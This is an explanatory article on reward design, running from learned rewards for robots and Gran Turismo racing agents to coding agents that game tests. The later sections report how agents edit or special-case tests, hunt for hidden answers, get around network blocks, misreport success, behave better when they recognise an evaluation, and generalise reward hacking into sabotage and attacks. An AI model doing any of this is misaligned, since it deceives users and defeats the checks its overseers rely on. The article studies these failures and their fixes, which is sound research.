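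Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, totals of 3 and 2 give a 73% probability that the option with the higher total is chosen. Fitting adjusts the rewards until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

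A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

A learned reward can be misspecified too. In the same article, OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where it appeared on camera to be gripping it. The evaluators approved, so the reward model learned to reward this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

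Correct judgements don't guarantee a correct reward either. In one test, Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start of training and took the answers from the game's real score. In Pong, the reward model sometimes rewarded the agent for not losing points but not for scoring them, so the agent played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The early clips had covered too little of the game, so Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting judgements throughout training.

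### From one sentence to reward code

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) started from the instruction "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They gave it to the language model GPT-4o with a description of the data available about the cars and the course, but not the game's code. Their system then repeated these steps four times:

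1. The language model describes a set of reward terms in English, turns them into Python code and chooses a weight for each. It does this ten times, and rewrites any reward function that fails to run.
2. A filter keeps the five reward functions that agree best with judgements from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, which can process video as well as text, compares the agents in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking.
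5. A person, in this case one of the researchers, watches the top agent and writes comments. The language model uses them to revise the reward, along with the winning code and a record of how much each term contributed during training.

After the last round, the researchers trained new agents from scratch on the final reward, for five times as long.

The search saves people's time but uses a lot of computing. A standard GT Sophy agent trains for about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, the twenty shorter training runs in one search add up to about 40 days on the same equipment, and one final agent takes another ten. That is five times the computing needed to train GT Sophy once, though its designers also trained many agents while tuning its reward by hand.

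### How the agents did against GT Sophy

The researchers tested the agents with one car on one track. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They included time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

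They ran the full system ten times. They also ran a version that wrote and trained only one reward per round, and another in which a language model gave the comments instead of a person.

| Version | Agents within both limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy | Average distance to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m (best agent) |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m (best agent) |
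| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m (best agent) |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The system can therefore match or beat a reward that experts refined for years, but it beat that reward in only three of ten runs. The distances are biased in the system's favour because they come from the best of ten agents. But the contact and off-track limits favour GT Sophy, as do the training settings, which the researchers took from GT Sophy unchanged. The human expert usually ranks in the top 5% of players, well below the champions GT Sophy had raced.

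Sony AI concludes that the most demanding step in applying reinforcement learning to a new field can be automated when people can describe the goal in words. In the runs without human comments, seven of the ten agents broke the limits, which is evidence against leaving people out entirely.

The filter probably contributed little. The researchers found that it needed about 100 judgements to predict the better agent reliably, but it had none in the first round and gained only ten per round. The full system's advantage over the one-reward version more likely came from training five agents and keeping the best.

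### Where the reward terms came from

The researchers sorted the terms in 200 generated reward functions into ten categories. The table compares these categories with the hand-written reward and gives the share of generated functions that included each one.

| Purpose | GT Sophy's reward | Generated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line | Forward progress (100%), bonus for crossing the finish line (15.5%) |
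| Track limits | Penalty for time with a tyre off course | Penalty for going out of bounds (100%), penalty for overtaking off the track (3.5%) |
| Contact with cars | Fixed penalty, plus one that depends on fault and speed difference | Penalty for collisions or reward for continuous safe driving (100%) |
| Walls | Penalty for hitting the wall | No separate category |
| Passing | Reward for gaining on nearby opponents, penalty for losing ground | Clean overtaking (59%), better race position (58.5%), closing on the car ahead (8.5%) |
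| Smoothness | Two penalties on steering changes | Penalty for jerky or inhuman movements (91%) |
| Choice of line | None | Reward for staying near the centre line (55%) |

According to the paper, both kinds of reward cover progress, collisions, track violations and passing. The language model almost certainly did not add these terms in response to agents' failures. All 200 functions have terms for progress, collisions and track limits, including those from the first round, which the model wrote before any agent had driven.

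The language model had a lot of relevant information. The instruction mentions rules and sportsmanship, and the prompt explains when a car counts as out of bounds. The researchers also took care to name and comment the data fields clearly. GT Sophy's reward had been public since 2022, so the model may have seen it in training. Fuchs and colleagues first rewarded progress alone, then added a wall penalty after their cars scraped along the walls. The language model could start from what people had learned that way. This makes it useful for racing, but its racing rewards are weak evidence that it would anticipate a missing term in a task nobody has written about.

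Ma and colleagues also trained agents to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible. These tasks are better tests of invention because nobody had tried them with reinforcement learning in this game. Judging by eye, one run was enough to produce each behaviour, but the researchers can't say how close the agents came to the best possible driving.

The language model also repeated a known mistake by encouraging the car to stay near the centre line in more than half of its rewards, a category the researchers labelled "optimal path following". A similar term led the rally agents to take poor lines. The missing wall category may matter less, since the collision or track-limit terms could have covered walls. But if a wall stands at the edge of the road, a car can scrape it with all four tyres in bounds.

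The generated rewards differed mostly in their weights. When the researchers adjusted those weights to match their best reward, the rewards' scores for recorded driving had an average correlation of nearly 1 with the best reward's. They then retrained agents on two poor rewards adjusted this way. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but hit other cars more often than the best reward's agent. So rewards that score recorded driving almost identically can still train agents that drive differently.

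Language models make more basic errors in other tasks. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for grid worlds in which an agent must complete tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. Often the agent accumulated bonuses without finishing the task, as the boat in the lagoon did, or the model misinterpreted the data it could use. In a small key-and-door task, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without extra rewards and 85.3% of the time with extra rewards the model wrote in one attempt.

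In a larger version of the task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without help and 97.6% of the time when the language model could revise its reward using training results and a description of common faults. But when Wang and colleagues also described the faults in the first prompt, revision no longer had a statistically clear advantage with any of three language models. Much of the benefit may have come from telling the model about mistakes that people already knew about.

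### Scoring a reward against a person's judgements

The filter in the Gran Turismo system uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced it. A person compares pairs of drives, and the designer checks which drive in each pair has the higher return. Let $P$ be the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. Let $X$ be the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is

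$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 when agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 for complete disagreement. The designer doesn't need to know the true reward.

In Knox's example, a reward ranks a driver who crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car, with both below a successful drive and above a guaranteed crash. If a person ranks the parked car above that driver but agrees with the rest of the order, five of the six possible pairs match, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so the coefficient can be fairly high even when the reward ranks a dangerous driver above a parked car. If nobody had asked the person about that pair, the coefficient would be 1.

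Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people tune rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, of which participants saw 15. All participants could see the return their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

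Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the five participants who did not see the coefficient. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups were very small. In the group without the coefficient, agents trained on one participant's reward landed 99% of the time, and agents trained on the other four rewards never landed. The participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

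In this study, a low coefficient was a good sign that a reward would fail, but a high one did not guarantee success. All three rewards that scored below 0.5 failed completely, including one that gave 20 points for crashing. Of the eight that scored above 0.6, two also failed completely, and a third, which scored 0.73, produced landings on the pad only 17% of the time. The game's standard reward scored just 0.62, yet its agents landed on the pad every time.

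### Learning the weights for a driving style

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly. For each pair of drives, let $y$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first and −1 if the judge prefers the second, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be their returns. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

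$$y \tanh\big(\alpha(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

where α controls how sharply the score responds to a difference in returns. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1. With α = 1, a reward that gets a pair wrong by 10 points loses hardly more than one that gets it wrong by 3, so a few mistaken labels cannot dominate the result. The usual method for fitting the Bradley–Terry model has no such limit.

The researchers first used Soft-TAC to make Gran Turismo agents faster. They ranked 56 solo drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 preferences without any human judgement, and learned only the reward's weight on progress. Soft-TAC raised this weight from the standard 1 to about 7, while the usual method lowered it to about 0.5. The best laps at the Le Mans track, averaged over 552 cars, took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the usual method and 276.0 with the standard reward.

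The two learned rewards had almost the same coefficient, 0.97 and 0.965, though their agents were seven seconds apart. The coefficient depends only on which recorded drive scores higher, so it can miss a change in the balance between speed and caution that matters a great deal in training.

Experts ranked videos of races for aggressive and timid driving, producing 118 preferences. The researchers learned one weight for overtaking and one for collisions, then picked the saved versions of each agent that best showed the desired style. They did the same with the standard reward. The table gives averages over the 552 cars, each starting last of 20.

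| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Collisions | Overtaking attempts | Finishing place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, aggressive versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Learned for aggression | 2.7–2.8 | 0–0.1 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Standard, timid versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| Learned for timidity | 0 | 2.2–4.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 19.2 |

The learned rewards clearly produced different styles, though picking versions alone also doubled the collisions under the standard reward. But the aggressive agents crashed far more than their standard counterparts without trying to overtake more often, so a designer who wanted a driver that fights for position would have got one that mostly hits other cars. The experts had treated collisions and driving off the track as signs of aggression, and the learned reward almost removed the penalty for contact.

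The timid reward worked even though its coefficient was about −0.27, meaning it ranked only about 37% of pairs the same way the experts did, assuming no ties. A designer filtering rewards by this coefficient would probably have discarded it.

### What the judge can't see

These methods move the designer's work from writing a formula to judging behaviour. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to define it, as with a backflip or sportsmanship. The quality of the reward then depends on what the judge notices, and much of what happens does not show on video.

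Christiano's team removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because viewers could not see those forces. A robot trained only on viewers' judgements could therefore strain its motors without losing reward. Similarly, a viewer might approve of a car that corners well without knowing it is overheating its tyres.

In the Gran Turismo system, the vision-language model received frame-by-frame data from the game as well as video. To check its judgement, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare videos of a sample of the agents. Random guessing would have matched their choices half the time.

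| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

The model agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but mostly because of the game data. People disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs, so matching them is a modest standard. Agreement also does not rule out errors that the people and the model share.

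The model also received only the first lap or the first three minutes of each race, whichever was shorter, although the videos ran for 10 to 30 minutes. An agent that drove cleanly at first and rammed its rivals on the last lap would have looked well behaved.

Short clips can cause the same problem as a low discount factor because they leave out later consequences. In a two-second clip of the invented bend, a judge would see the wall-scraping car pull ahead but not fall behind afterwards. The judge might still object to the contact, but would not know from the clip that it made the lap slower. When Muslimani and colleagues recalculated the coefficient from parts of full races, it matched the full-race result only for segments of at least 500 time steps.

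Each summary figure leaves out part of what happened in a race. Total contact time doesn't show who caused a collision or whether it ruined someone's race. Before the researchers measured time off the track, an agent that cut corners could appear to have won cleanly.

Designers can also keep a hand-written reward and use judgements only to correct it. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* asks people to compare an agent trained on the written reward with a trusted reference policy. It then changes the reward only for steps that the written formula scored too highly. In racing, a person could compare a wall-scraping car with a careful driver, and the method would lower the reward for scraping. The comparison shows the judge the behaviour that the flawed reward encourages, but the judge still has to recognise what is wrong with it.

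## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Software seems easier to judge than racing, because a computer can run a program and check its output within seconds. AI companies therefore use automatic tests to train language models that write code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. The model works as a coding agent, a program that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little supervision. It receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and it earns a reward if its changes pass a set of hidden tests.

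### From test results to training

Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are the text and commands it writes. In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

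If four of eight attempts pass, each pass has a value of 1. If only one passes, its value is about 2.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The value doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. On a problem that the model can't yet solve, a shortcut may be the only pass in its group, and training then reinforces it more strongly than it reinforces a genuine solution to an easier problem.

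Passing tests is a proxy for correct software, much as distance gained is a proxy for good racing. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts any list of numbers and tests it on three lists. A function that only stores the three expected answers would pass, and so would a correct one. Software developers usually have no measure like lap time to check the proxy against, because a program may have to handle far more inputs than anyone could try. They can add tests or read the code, but both take work.

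### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the most capable models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, were reward hacking. One exploit replaced the clock function that a scoring program relied on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's test of whether instructions would help prevent reward hacking.

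| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

These percentages could come from as few as 20 attempts per instruction. If so, 80% and 70% differ by only two attempts. The table is good evidence that asking didn't stop the hacking, but it can't show which wording worked best. A smaller independent check, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 hacked far more than four other models, often after the testers had told it not to.

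METR had to identify the cheating in each attempt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by building tasks in which every pass violates the task's specification. They adapted tasks from two collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (faults from real software projects). In one version of each task, they changed the expected answer in a single test, for example requiring a count of 3 where the correct count is 2. In the other, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the original correct fix still passed.

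Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that changed how values were compared for equality.

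These rates don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where a correct program passes the tests and an agent may have no reason to look for another way to pass. *Steering RL training*, published in December 2025, raises the separate objection that a wrong test can give the model conflicting instructions, so the model may pass because it is confused about what the user wants. This objection fits one prompt Zhong's team tried, which asked the model both to follow the description and to pass every test. It is less convincing for the main results, because those agents had explicit instructions to stop.

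### Measurements from 2026

Newer benchmarks often make it possible to complete a task honestly and test whether agents do so. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. HoneyBench also uses environments with planted temptations, and peralice (2026) gives early results from it in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that report tests of a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on impossible coding problems.

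| Model | Date | Test | Rate of hacking | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February–March 2026 | METR's early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, audited by the company Cursor | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero |
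| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | Planted shortcuts | 76.1% | *BAITBENCH* |
| Kimi K2.5 | August 2026 | Planted shortcuts | 20.8% | *BAITBENCH* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | HoneyBench | About 30% | peralice |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | HoneyBench | About 10% | peralice |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears three times, with rates from 45% to 80%, so a model's rate means little unless the task is also given. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked in any run on a set of competition mathematics problems, but an automatic check flagged most runs on a benchmark of calling software functions. Models also differed in how they hacked. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 instances of hacking per run, nearly always by writing training data based on test questions that had been answered incorrectly. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly by repeating an experiment with different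 random seeds and keeping the best score. Human researchers do that too, and some would call it carelessness.

Measured rates of hacking also depend on how it is defined. In one BAITBENCH task, where the data contained nothing to predict from, agents frequently read the correct answers in the test set and used them to compare candidate models. The judges classed only 16.3% of the solutions as hacking, because they were told to count reading the answers only if the submitted solution used the leak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reduces reliance on judgement by planting flaws in 89 coding environments and automatically detecting when an agent uses one.

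Hacking can also make measurements of a model's ability unreliable. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's ability.

The problem looks much milder in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%, though this figure leaves out less severe cases. In one severe case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then told the user that the conversion was complete. A user with no reason to doubt such a report may never find the missing test.

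The newest models seem to cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice's results for Fable 5.2 agree, with a large caveat. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

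If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, benchmarks will understate how often it cheats in use. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's system card for the related Mythos 5.2 reported that such recognition shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little idea of how its behaviour changed. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 exploited weak scoring on an ordinary task, and judged that it took advantage of poor graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

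### What the racing network could not know

The Gran Turismo network had no representation of what Fuchs and his colleagues wanted beyond what it had learned from the reward. They could have added an input meaning "please don't use the walls", but that number would have had no effect until the network was trained to respond to it.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about programming, cheating and what customers expect, and they can often say that a shortcut isn't what the user asked for. Zhang describes agents that disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task with an error in its answer key. Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was incorrect and suspected that it would earn the reward anyway.

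A model's own account of its behaviour is still weak evidence of the cause. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, and they often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

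When a racing car scrapes along the wall, the designers can look for the cause in the reward, the horizon or the car's limited skill. A coding agent that games a test may have the same problems, but it may also have misunderstood the request, or understood it and given passing the test more weight. It may game a test even when no reward is at stake. GPT-5 had finished training when Zhong's team tested it, so passing an impossible task earned it no reward. It was presumably acting on tendencies it had already learned.

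Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing what the model believes. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a July 2026 study, described in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* ("When AI learns to treat people differently") by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026). They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader, the program that scores answers, rewarded finishing the task even by lying. The other learned the reverse.

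In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but then could finish its task only by editing it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases, it mostly did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders wanted. Better-written instructions would not correct a model like that, because it could already identify what its developers wanted.

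### Misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a language model that cheats on tests in training can learn something much broader than the cheats themselves. They started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet become an assistant. They taught it about certain exploits, either through hints in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Claude's development in which it could cheat.

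The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to deceive, reason about harmful goals, cooperate with hackers and sabotage safety research. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* emphasises that nobody had trained or told it to do these things. Ordinary training on human feedback afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks.

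The researchers then changed only the instructions during training. In one version, which researchers call inoculation prompting, they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. It still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by roughly 75–90%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict instructions against hacking increased this misbehaviour.

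A racing network would have learned the same thing from all these runs, since the reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same. A language model also learns from the instructions in its prompt. Rewarding a shortcut reinforces defying the user if the prompt forbids it, but reinforces doing something permitted if the prompt allows it. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* offers a similar explanation, in which the model infers from its training what kind of character it should play. Rogero cautions that nobody understands the effect well, and that later work found misbehaviour that appeared only in particular contexts.

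Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at AISI with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used programming contest problems with three planted exploits, and removed the easy problems. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to hack under most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to.

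The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the two Olmo models trained on invented documents, it averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. In another variant, hacking was associated with less misbehaviour in the largest model.

In two of the four models, training on documents about reward hacking raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. Some of the spread that Anthropic set out to explain may therefore come from the documents themselves. Inoculation didn't clearly help. In a small test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest rates on two measures came with inoculation prompts. But these models were probably much weaker than Anthropic's, and Golechha's team used a stricter judge that counted only clearly malign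 answers, so their lower rates don't refute Anthropic's study.

Even the hacking may be harder to teach than these results suggest. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned it very slowly on about 750 coding problems unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models generalized it to new problems much more readily after training on examples, though two GPT-OSS models had failed to learn it from documents and rewards in Golechha's experiment.

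In Anthropic's larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It also gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it. But it behaved well in tests with no clear grader, and the researchers found no research sabotage or attempts at self-preservation. The hacking had apparently taught the model to pursue a high score by almost any means, but had done less to make it harmful in general than the 2025 study suggested.

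The simulations copied real events. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause (*Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*).

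### Repairs and their measured effects

Clearer instructions are the cheapest repair, and one that nobody could have tried on the racing car. Their effect varies enormously.

| Model | Tasks | Weaker or no instruction | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Contradictory LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Contradictory LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Contradictory SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
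| Claude Opus 4.1 | Contradictory SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the rest from *Reward Hacking*. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, which suggests that on short problems it had mostly taken the request to be about passing the tests. The same kind of instruction helped much less on larger projects, and Opus 4.6's measured rate on computer-use tasks went up. In BAITBENCH, a prompt about producing valid results lowered hacking by only 6 percentage points on average. Instructions therefore seem to fix misunderstandings fairly well but work much less well against a learned preference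 for the score.

Letting agents end a task by reporting that it needs a person's attention can work better. When Zhong's team gave agents this option, cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stopping is the right response to an impossible programming task, although standing still was useless in the car race. The option reduced the agents' performance on normal tasks relatively little.

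Developers can also protect the tests. When Zhong's team hid them, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding tests also works only if agents can't find them or the answer elsewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* describes agents that search a project's recorded history for the answer and, if that fails, search the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the tests. When the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain requests to the code-hosting site GitHub during training, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

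Repairs to the training environments address the cause most directly, because they stop the shortcut from earning a reward. Their effect is hard to isolate in commercial models, because a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways. Zhong's team found that newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, but other changes between the models could have contributed. Anthropic reports that the biased reasoning it found in its cybersecurity incidents has declined across its models. It attributes the decline to updated training environments and has some evidence for this. The Qwen team found that penalising specific patterns of hacking during training reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

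Developers who can't close every loophole have to decide whether to forbid shortcuts in the model's instructions. Forbidding them usually reduces cheating when people use the finished model. But if the model cheats anyway during training and earns the reward, it may learn to disobey instructions. Anthropic's results support permitting shortcuts during training and forbidding them afterwards, but AISI's results with inoculation were unclear, so this approach may not work for other models.
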